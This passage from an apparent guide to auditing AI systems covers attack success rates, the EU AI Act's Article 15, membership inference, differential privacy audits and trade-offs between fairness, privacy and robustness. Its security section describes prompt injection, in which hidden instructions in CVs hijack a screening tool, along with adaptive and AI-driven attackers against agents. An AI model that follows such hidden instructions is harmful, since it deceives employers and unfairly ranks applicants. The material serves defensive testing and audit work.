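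No current fix fully protects against hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a hijacked system can do. An auditor can test these limits by giving the tool hostile instructions and recording which files it can open and whether it can send anything out. The auditor has to check the tool's actions as well as its replies, because a hijacked tool can still produce a normal-looking summary.

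### What an attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what the auditor counts as a success. Suppose testers add hidden text to the CVs of 100 unqualified applicants. The text raises 40 of the scores, lifts 12 of them above the cut-off, and gets three applicants an interview because the recruiter notices nothing wrong. The attack success rate could then be 40%, 12% or 3%. The most useful figure is probably 12% for an audit of the model, because the cut-off decides who reaches a recruiter, and 3% for an audit of the whole hiring process.

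The attack success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, for agent hijacking. The upgraded model resisted the attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor, so an auditor who used only those attacks would have reported a large improvement in security. The centre then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the success rate rose sharply.

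Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate in the centre's tests rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated each attack several times. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, three tries would raise the average to 92%. The observed 80% suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time and others hardly ever did.

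The auditor should report a result for each attack, as for each condition in a robustness audit. An average success rate of only 2% could mean that one attack out of 50 works every time and the others never work.

### Two calculations and their limits

Suppose the testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds. If each try has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

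> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If every attack in a test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of how high the true attack success rate could still be. For 300 tries, that is about 1%.

An attack that works 1% of the time may sound harmless, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries is:

> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

With 300 tries, the chance is 95%. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the auditor needs about 58 times as many tries as the attacker will make, and all of them must fail. That is about 5,800 tries for an attacker with 100, and about 117,000 for the CV-writing service with its 2,000 submissions. An automated suite can run 117,000 tries, but human testers can't.

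Both calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This is reasonable for an attacker who repeats one attack against a system whose answers are partly random, but not for one who learns from each failure. A random guess at a lock's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, and 300 random guesses would all fail about 97% of the time. But if the lock showed which digits were right after each guess, anyone could open it in ten guesses or fewer, and a test with 300 random guesses would not reveal this weakness.

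AI systems can give similar feedback. If the employer's website showed applicants their scores, they could keep each change that raised their score and drop the rest. Attackers have evaded classifiers without seeing the model's weights, typically using fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers used, and an attacker could try others.

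Researchers have repeatedly found that defences which passed fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

An auditor can make part of the testing adaptive by using a second AI system as the attacker. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an AI agent, reads its replies, and changes its approach from turn to turn. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. A test that stops after one turn would therefore make these agents look almost perfectly secure, even if later attacks succeed.

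Criminals can also automate this kind of learning. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a June 2026 investigation into attackers who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them out and reported the results. A threat model in which attackers give up after a few dozen failures is therefore becoming harder to justify.

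An adaptive test can't prove that a system is secure either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. They still consider testing before release worthwhile, because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too much trouble for most attackers. The report should therefore state how much effort the testers made and what they found, rather than declare the tool secure. For example, it could say that four testers with full access to the model spent 200 hours and got no unqualified applicant above the cut-off.

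### Article 15 and penetration tests

Many organisations already pay for penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break into their networks, servers, accounts and software. These tests matter for AI systems too, since someone with a stolen administrator password might be able to copy the model or change its training data. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who, in February 2026, used commercial AI services to exploit stolen credentials on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which are weaknesses a good penetration test should find.

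A penetration test could find no faults in an employer's systems even if its CV-screening tool is easy to manipulate. An applicant can hide instructions to the tool in a CV and submit it through the normal upload form while every password and permission works as intended.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of problem. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article then names several attacks specific to AI. A rough comparison looks like this:

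| Problem | Article 15 | Ordinary penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator password | Covered by the general duty | Yes |
| Poisoned training data or pre-trained components | Named | Only if the attacker has to break in to change them |
| Misleading inputs | Named | Rarely |
| Model theft through queries | Probably covered, as a confidentiality attack | Rarely |
| Hidden instructions in documents | Not named, but probably covered as inputs designed to cause mistakes | Only if the client asks for it |

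A penetration tester can cover more of the table if the contract includes the model, its training data and the documents it takes as input, so the buyer should check the contract's scope before relying on the result.

Article 15 covers more than a penetration test does, but it is much less specific. It doesn't prescribe a security test, and the measures it requires against named attacks apply only "where appropriate". Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will supply the details. Until those standards are ready, the provider has to choose its own threat model and pass mark, and should be able to justify both.

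Where appropriate, the article also requires providers to have measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, as well as prevent them. An attack success rate doesn't measure detection, response or resolution. An auditor can test detection and response by not telling the staff who run the tool when attacks will happen, then recording whether anyone notices 2,000 suspicious CVs and how long they take to act.

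## Running a privacy audit

A privacy audit is concerned with harm to the people whose records were used to train a model, whereas model theft harms the company that owns the model. The term covers both a legal review of how an organisation uses personal data and a technical test of what a finished model reveals about its training data.

### Legal review and technical test

A legal reviewer asks why the organisation needs the data, whether the law allows the use, and what could go wrong for the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) that EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The EDPB's draft DPIA template has fields for the data, the purposes, any secondary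 uses, the context and the means of processing. The board invited comments on the draft until 9 June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026).

A technical tester attacks the model and counts how often the attack works. The warehouse employer's hiring tool could pass the legal check and fail this test, or the reverse. If the vendor had a sound legal basis for using old applications and documented everything, but the model memorised individual CVs, an outsider might be able to work out who had applied. A vendor that copied CVs from a jobs website with no legal basis would have broken the law, even if it added so much noise during training that no attack works.

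The legal conclusions of a privacy audit sometimes depend on its technical findings. Some vendors say their model is anonymous, which would take the model itself outside data protection law. According to an EDPB opinion (2024), authorities should judge such claims case by case. The chance of obtaining training data about individuals, either by direct extraction or through queries, has to be insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A vendor can't show this with paperwork alone, or with a weak test attack.

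According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the same opinion confirms that developers can rely on "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training if they pass a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. Auditors can't settle any of these points by running attacks on the model.

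### The likelihood-ratio attack

The basic technical test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether someone's record was in the training data. That fact can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns that he has HIV.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood-ratio attack, which is still one of the strongest. For the hiring tool, it would work like this:

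1. The auditor picks a record, such as one applicant's CV and the recruiter's decision on it.
2. She trains many models of the same kind on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record and half don't.
3. She gives the CV to each of these reference models and notes p, the probability it assigns to the recruiter's actual decision. She converts p to ln(p / (1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
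4. She fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
5. She gives the CV to the vendor's model and calculates how much likelier its answer is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve.

Suppose the converted values average 4 for models trained with the record and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The vendor's model gives the recruiter's decision a probability of 98.9%, which converts to 4.5. The ratio of the two curves at 4.5 is e³, so this output is about 20 times more likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't.

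The reference models take a lot of computation to train, but the auditor can reuse them for every record if each record is in a random half of the samples. They are needed because any decent model will be confident about an easy record, such as a typical CV, even if it wasn't trained on that record. An older attack ignores this and labels a record a member of the training data whenever the model fits it well. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures that the model fitted best, where it should have been most reliable.

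### Choosing the threshold

The auditor now has a score for each record and must decide how high a score must be for her to guess "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members she correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members she mistakes for members.

Carlini and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

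On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack was only slightly more accurate on average than the older attack (63.8% versus 59.4%), but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of members while the older attack identified essentially none.

### Differential privacy and empirical epsilon

A vendor can limit leakage in advance by training with differential privacy. The definition compares two datasets that differ by one person's record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

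> P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record) + δ

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's record can raise the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. With ε = 1, the record can make a result about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times, which is a very weak limit. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, often most for small groups.

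An attack's success puts a floor under ε. Let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability of S with the record is then the true positive rate, and the probability of S without it is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

> TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the false positive rate and taking logarithms gives:

> ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

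If an attack identifies 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is zero, then the empirical epsilon, a lower bound on ε, is ln(0.01 / 0.001) = ln 10, or about 2.3.

A mathematical proof about the training method gives an upper bound on ε, while an attack gives a lower bound. If a vendor claims ε = 1 and the auditor's attack reliably shows that ε is at least 2.3, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If the vendor claims ε = 8, the same result is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it.

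Reliability is hard to establish because both rates are estimates. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the example's rates are based on ten correct identifications and one false one. Using the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate, at 95% confidence overall, reduces the floor to zero. With 100,000 of each, the floor would be about 2.0. Both calculations assume that the guesses are independent.

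A buyer should also ask what the vendor means by datasets that differ by one record. In most software libraries, the difference is one record added or removed, which is the right comparison for hiding whether someone applied. But an outsider may already know that a woman applied and want to find out whether the recruiter rejected her. The relevant comparison is then between her real record and one with a different decision. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a method with ε = 1 for adding or removing a record may guarantee only ε = 2, with a larger δ, for replacing one. The attacks in the paper extracted more than the add-or-remove guarantee would allow, but no more than the replacement guarantee allows.

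### How the attack sets the verdict

PrivacyGuard is a free library from Meta that runs privacy attacks and converts the results into these numbers. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *PrivacyGuard* on a classifier they had trained on about 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran two variants of the likelihood-ratio attack with seven reference models. The stronger variant compares models trained with and without each picture. The other needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the picture, and it tests whether the audited model is unusually confident for a model that was not trained on it.

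| | Stronger variant | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical epsilon, at a true positive rate of 1% | 2.37 | 1.11 |
| AUC | 0.607 | 0.530 |

AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used in a robustness audit. Here it is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An epsilon of 2.37 corresponds to flagging members about 11 times as often as non-members, and 1.11 to about three times as often. A company with an internal epsilon limit of 2 would reject the model if it ran the stronger attack, but release it if it ran only the one that takes less compute.

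These numbers are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. Melis and colleagues tested a third attack, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), which compares each record with many others and needs only a few reference models. The 95% interval for epsilon ran from −0.75 to 1.76 with the attack's default setting and from −0.70 to 0.70 with automatic tuning, although the AUC was almost the same (0.567 and 0.568). A negative epsilon means the attack flagged non-members more often than members. Both intervals include zero, so at this threshold neither result is good evidence of leakage.

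PrivacyGuard calculates an interval for each of up to 396 thresholds and reports the highest upper end as the empirical epsilon. By that rule, the default version of the third attack would score at least 1.76. This convention is reasonable for a company that wants an early warning, since it is unlikely to understate how well the attack worked. But the upper end does not establish a minimum epsilon, and picking the highest of several hundred makes a large value more likely by chance. An auditor who wants to disprove a vendor's claim should fix the threshold beforehand and use the lower end. The 2.37 and 1.11 are also best treated as estimates, not guaranteed minimums.

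A low score from a weak attack is not evidence that a model is safe. An auditor who guessed by tossing a coin would get an empirical epsilon of about zero for any model, even one that revealed its training data on request. An attack that uses seven reference models isn't very strong either. With 256, Carlini and colleagues got the 8.4% described above, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4. They attacked a different CIFAR-10 classifier, so the gap isn't entirely due to the attack, but an auditor with a bigger budget might well have measured an epsilon above 2.37 for Meta's model.

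The audit claim therefore has to describe the attack. For the hiring tool, it could be:

> An attacker with query access to version 2.3, similar CVs and 64 reference models identifies at most 0.5% of the applicants in the training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Many runs, one run or none

The original way to estimate epsilon is to train the model again and again, with and without one test record, and see how well an attacker can tell the results apart. It needs hundreds or thousands of training runs, which few companies would pay for. Researchers have since developed two cheaper approaches:

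| | Many-run | One-run | Zero-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Hundreds or thousands of runs | One run, which can produce the final model | None |
| What the auditor controls | Whether each run includes the test record | Which of many test records the run includes | Nothing |
| Main assumption | The runs are independent | Chance alone decided which records went in | The auditor can correct for differences between members and non-members |
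| Main weakness | Cost | Can miss serious leaks even with the best attack | Fails if members and non-members look too different |

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, introduced a sound version of the one-run audit. The auditor prepares, say, 2,000 test records and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, she guesses which records went in, and may abstain when she is unsure. If δ is zero, she can expect to get at most this share of her guesses right:

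> e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 1, the share is 73%. If she makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right, ε is at least about 1.25, with 95% confidence. Steinke and colleagues proved that this reasoning holds even though the guesses all concern one model and so aren't independent.

A one-run audit of an image classifier with a proven ceiling of ε = 4 found a floor of 1.8. The auditors could see the model's intermediate states during training. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits with access only to the model's outputs give much lower floors and may understate the real risk.

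Even with better attacks, a one-run audit can miss serious privacy leaks. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three simple programs that provide no differential privacy but look nearly private in a one-run audit. The first publishes a single record, chosen at random. This exposes one person's data, but the auditor learns nothing about the other records and can only guess. The second publishes the whole dataset on rare occasions and otherwise publishes nothing, so a single run will probably miss the leak. The third takes a yes-or-no answer from each person and publishes only whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Someone who knows everybody else's answer can work out the last one, but the auditor doesn't know the others. An audit with enough runs would expose all three programs.

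Real training methods are less extreme, and the statistical methods are improving. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower bounds that matched the true values for several common algorithms, including some with δ above zero, for which earlier one-run methods had always given bounds that were too low.

An outside auditor usually can't influence training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The auditor needs some records that were definitely in the training data and some that definitely weren't. The paper compares the one-run audit to a randomised medical trial and the zero-run audit to an observational study, in which the two groups may have differed from the start.

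Suppose an auditor of the hiring tool uses applications from 2022 as members and applications from 2026 as non-members. The newer CVs mention newer software, so she could tell the two sets apart without querying the model, and a naive audit would count her correct guesses as leakage. To correct for this, she trains a separate classifier to estimate, from a record's content alone, how likely it is to be a member, and then gives less credit for guesses that the content makes easy.

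The correction can be large. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues audited a small language model after 150 passes through its training text, using machine-written passages as non-members. Without the correction, the floor was 1.86. With it, the floor was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the classifier. (These values are on a scale called μ, which also measures privacy loss but is not interchangeable with ε.)

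Sometimes no correction can make an audit informative. Some researchers have used emails from the energy company Enron as members and a collection of spam as non-members. Classifiers without access to the audited model could tell the two apart with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected floor fell to zero. Even an ordinary held-out test set can be a poor source of non-members. In a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could tell the training pictures from the supposedly equivalent test pictures with an AUC of up to 0.847.

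### Faults in privacy libraries

Vendors rarely write their own differential privacy code. They use a library, and the vendor's stated epsilon is only as good as the library's code. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Some of the faults are easy to understand:

- SmartNoise SDK capped extreme values to limit each person's influence, then did the calculation with the uncapped data.
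- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the amount of noise for some terms from only the lower end of a variable's range. For a variable between 0 and 10, the result was no noise at all.
- MOSTLY AI's engine applied two privacy-consuming steps to some columns but counted only one, so the real epsilon for that part was twice the reported one.
- Opacus used the exact number of training records in its calculations, although its definition of privacy treats that number as secret. This matters mainly for small datasets.

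A test of outputs alone would probably miss the SmartNoise fault, because it appears only when someone's record contains an extreme value, and the tester would have to think of trying one. Real systems also chain many noisy steps. The noise from the correct steps can hide a faulty one, and a tester might need an impractical number of runs to see the difference. A tester who detected a violation still wouldn't know which step had caused it.

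Cebere, Erb and colleagues therefore examined the internal steps of the programs. They ran each program on a small dataset and recorded the result of every noisy step. Then they changed one person's record and ran the program again, forcing each noisy step to return the same result as before. In a correct program, everything outside the noisy steps should stay the same, and the inputs to those steps should differ by no more than the program declares. Any other difference is a fault, and the recording shows where it occurred. The method needs access to the source code, so an auditor who can only query the finished model can't use it.

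Their audit found no violations in the tested parts of several libraries, including OpenDP, JAX Privacy and Google's differential privacy library. That doesn't prove those libraries correct, because a fault may appear only with data that nobody tried. The audit stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so there may be more than the 13 it found. They reported the faults to the maintainers, and newer versions may have fixed them. An auditor should record which version of the library the vendor used and ask for the tests to be rerun on it.

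### Membership tests on language models

The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of compute for language models, because each reference model is itself a language model. Many researchers have therefore used attacks that need less compute. Some reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they had used text from after the model's training cut-off as non-members, so the attack could succeed by recognising newer text. In properly controlled tests, these attacks often barely beat guessing.

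*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports strong attacks that required training more than 4,000 reference models. These had between 10 million and one billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In typical training settings, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack.

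Training repeatedly on the same data raised one model's AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A hospital or employer that adapts a language model to its own records often has a small dataset and goes through it several times, so it shouldn't assume that a result below 0.7 applies to its model.

A low AUC also doesn't mean that every individual is protected. If an attack on a model trained on a million patients identified 1,000 of them with certainty and revealed nothing about the rest, its AUC would be 0.5005. Hayes and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be more exposed.

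An individual's risk can also change when a vendor retrains on the same data. The chance of correctly guessing whether a given text was in the training data varied considerably with the random order of that data, enough to turn many guesses from right to wrong. The vendor therefore can't carry a membership result over from one trained model to the next.

### Extraction of text

A membership test starts with a record the auditor already has, while in an extraction test the auditor tries to get the model to produce text that an outsider doesn't have. Melis and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, an open language model, on 10,000 Enron emails. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each email and checked whether it continued with the next 50. When the model always output the most likely next token, it reproduced about 4.5% of the continuations exactly.

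Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user who tries again may get a different answer. On a single try with random sampling, 1.4% of the continuations had a better than even chance of being reproduced, and 6.8% had a chance above 1%. As in a security audit, small chances add up over many tries. At 1% per try, 230 tries give a 90% chance of success, and a script could run them in minutes. An auditor who tests each email once will miss most of these cases. She should also test similar emails that were not in the training data, because a model can complete a standard legal footer without having memorised anyone's email.

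A text can be easy to identify as a member but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested the 713 members that their attack had correctly identified, and could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. The most exposed one would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting it. An auditor therefore can't substitute one test for the other. If a company trains a chatbot on staff emails, the extraction test matters most, because the emails may contain passwords or medical details. If an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records, it also needs the membership test, because the model could reveal who the patients are without repeating any of their notes.

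## When the audit types conflict

When a model fails one audit, the developer will usually change it, and the change can worsen its result in another audit. The addiction clinic, for instance, might retrain its model with differential privacy to hide who its patients are, and find that it works less well for its few patients over seventy. Owotogbe and colleagues list such trade-offs among the difficulties of robustness auditing, because a more robust model may be less fair or less private.

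Audits can also conflict when nobody has changed the model. In a measurement conflict, two tests give different results because they measure different things, and stating the audit claim more precisely usually resolves it. In an evidence conflict, the organisation needs data for one audit that it would have to delete to satisfy a privacy audit, so it has to find a safer way to hold and use that data. Only a design conflict may require trading some of one desirable property for more of another.

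### Two tests, two questions

Two privacy tests of the same model can disagree even when they use the same attack. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked face recognition models by model inversion. The attacker has a copy of the model and adjusts computer-generated faces until the model classifies them as a particular person in its training data. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then tests whether each face resembles that person.

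For one model, the usual evaluator matched 43% of the faces to the right person. A second evaluator, which Smith and colleagues had trained to resist small deceptive changes, matched 90% of the same faces. Smith and colleagues don't treat either figure as the truth. An auditor who reports either figure has to name the evaluator, and could also show the faces to people, since much of the harm comes from people recognising the faces.

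Formal guarantees can mislead in a similar way. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) compares private methods that all meet the same guarantee (ε = 2, δ = 0.08) but give an attacker substantially different chances of success. Each pair of values describes only one point on a method's privacy curve, and the attacker's chances also depend on the rest of the curve. A tester who attacked the models might therefore find differences that a lawyer comparing the guarantees on paper would miss.

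### Private training and small groups

DP-SGD limits each record's influence by capping its gradient, the adjustment to the model's weights that would improve its answer on that record. Records from a small group tend to have large gradients, because the model has seen few similar ones and still gets them wrong. The cap therefore removes more of what the model could learn from them, and the added noise can drown out the rest.

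Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model got 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s right. A model trained privately, at an ε of about 6.2, got 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s right. Capping each example's influence or adding noise, without the other, reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. They found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, which were also rare in the training data.

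Later work shows that the effect is common but not universal. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority on two standard tabular datasets. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested six datasets at ε = 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the accuracy gap between groups widened significantly on four. The result also depended on the measure. The gap between men and women in income prediction widened in accuracy but not in AUC, while the gap between people with and without vision difficulties in employment prediction widened only in AUC.

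Developers often train the private model with the same settings, such as the learning rate, that worked for the ordinary model. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing new settings for the private model raised its accuracy on all six datasets. The new settings narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but completely removed the harm from private training on only one of those three. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor's stated ε includes the tuning.

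Pre-training can make a bigger difference. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) started with models already trained on other images and used private training only to adapt them. Accuracy was within a few percent of the best non-private results on four datasets, and the medical models had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones.

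The amount of data still affects the results of private training. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a chest X-ray model had an AUROC of 87% at ε = 7.89 and 83% at the strictest privacy setting. But on a smaller dataset, private training noticeably disadvantaged some age groups once ε was about 1 or lower. The overall loss of accuracy also varies widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, lists a skin-image model whose accuracy fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3, and a model for brain-wave and sensor data that lost only 0.6 points at ε = 1.

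A vendor can't excuse a large gap just by saying that private training causes gaps. It should show which settings, pre-trained models and extra data it tried.

### Adversarial training and leakage

Developers often use adversarial training to protect a model against evasion attacks. They alter training inputs to fool the model, then train it to answer correctly anyway. The model learns to keep its answer stable in a small region around every training record, which gives each record more influence over the model. Its answers may be less stable around new records, and a membership attack can use that difference to infer which records were in the training data.

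*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences and found that all of them increased membership leakage. One robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 points for an ordinary model.

Song and colleagues measured leakage as the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. The defences multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of faces, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on pictures of clothing. For example, if an attack was right 55% of the time on an ordinary model, its advantage would be 10%, and multiplying that by 4.5 would raise the attack's accuracy to 72.5%.

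Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship for reconstructed faces. In earlier work, a model's accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs had predicted leakage almost perfectly (a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit), but only for three privacy defences. Newer defences seemed to avoid the trade-off, and the fit fell to 0.317 when Smith and colleagues included them. They then changed the attack's loss function, which scores its progress, and made its steps ten times larger. The attack's success rate against one of these defences rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. With the stronger attacks and the second evaluator, the fit rose to 0.740.

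Much of the apparent escape therefore came from how it was measured, because the standard attack had failed on models that still held the information. The finding applies to image classifiers and to attackers who have the model's weights, so it is little evidence about a credit model that outsiders can only query. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a defence can prevent reconstruction without making the model easier to fool.

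Membership leakage looks easier to reduce without losing robustness. *DeMem* (2024) describes a change to adversarial training that reduced leakage on two image datasets while preserving robustness. Ordinary differential privacy had disproportionately harmed the records with little privacy risk, which the model needed to stay robust. Evidence is mixed on whether private training itself makes models easier to fool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites two 2021 studies that found it could, and a later analysis that found private models can also be robust.

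### Adversarial training and gaps between classes

Adversarial training can also make a model less even-handed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared a model's errors on different classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, which has equal numbers of each class:

| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered pictures, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Errors on unaltered pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
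| Errors under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Errors under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Cats, already the harder class, lost far more accuracy than cars and gained much less protection. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which one class is more spread out and so harder to classify. They prove that, even with equal numbers of examples in each class, making the best straight-line classifier robust moves its boundary towards the harder class, which raises errors for that class and lowers them for the easier one.

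The experiment gives an auditor a reason to compare demographic groups again after a developer has used adversarial training. It does not show that the training harms any of those groups, because cats and cars are not groups of people. Several researchers have proposed fixes, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the results as unsatisfactory.

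### Fairness constraints and leakage

A fairness constraint limits the gap in error rates between groups during training. If the model has too few examples to learn a general pattern for some group, it can satisfy the constraint by memorising that group's training records. A membership attack can then more easily detect that those people were in the training data.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found this with decision trees trained on law students' records. For the subgroup on which the original model was least accurate, the fairness constraint raised accuracy from 43.4% to 54.3% on the training data, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new data. It also raised the accuracy of a membership attack on the subgroup from 71.1% to 81.8%. People in this subgroup lost a lot of privacy, while decisions about future applicants like them would barely improve.

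Chang and Shokri call the subgroup "unprivileged" because the model is inaccurate on it. In this experiment, the subgroup was students with the negative outcome from the larger racial group, which made up 84% of the data. For students with the same outcome from the smaller racial group, attack accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the extra leakage falls on a minority.

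On artificial data, Chang and Shokri reduced leakage with a different repair, adjusting the model's outputs after training. Attack accuracy on the worst-served subgroup fell from 63.9% to 55%. But the adjustment closed the gap between subgroups mainly by making the model worse for another subgroup, where its accuracy on new data fell from 84.7% to 47.9%.

According to *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), there was strong evidence that group fairness and individual privacy were incompatible. That conclusion now looks too general. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five fairness methods and more than 400 neural networks on three face-image datasets. Existing privacy attacks worked less well on the fairer models, partly because those models were less confident about most of their training data.

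But existing attacks were weak against models with only two possible answers, so some of the reassurance came from weak tests. Tian and colleagues built an attack that compares the original model's answers with those of the fairer one. It worked better because the fairness correction had changed the answers for training records differently from those for other records. A vendor that corrects a biased tool should therefore switch off the old version, and its privacy auditor should assume that some outsiders have saved the old scores.

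### Retesting after a repair

Most of these side effects involve memorisation or overfitting, according to Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect others. An auditor can use their findings to decide what to retest:

| Repair | Intended effect | Also retest |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Less leakage | Gaps between groups, evasion, poisoning |
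| Adversarial training | Fewer successful evasion attacks | Membership leakage, reconstruction, gaps between groups |
| Fairness constraints | Smaller gaps between groups | Membership leakage, evasion, poisoning |
| Removing unusual training records | Less poisoning | Leakage of the remaining records, accuracy for small groups |
| Showing explanations to users | Easier to detect bias | Membership leakage, model theft |

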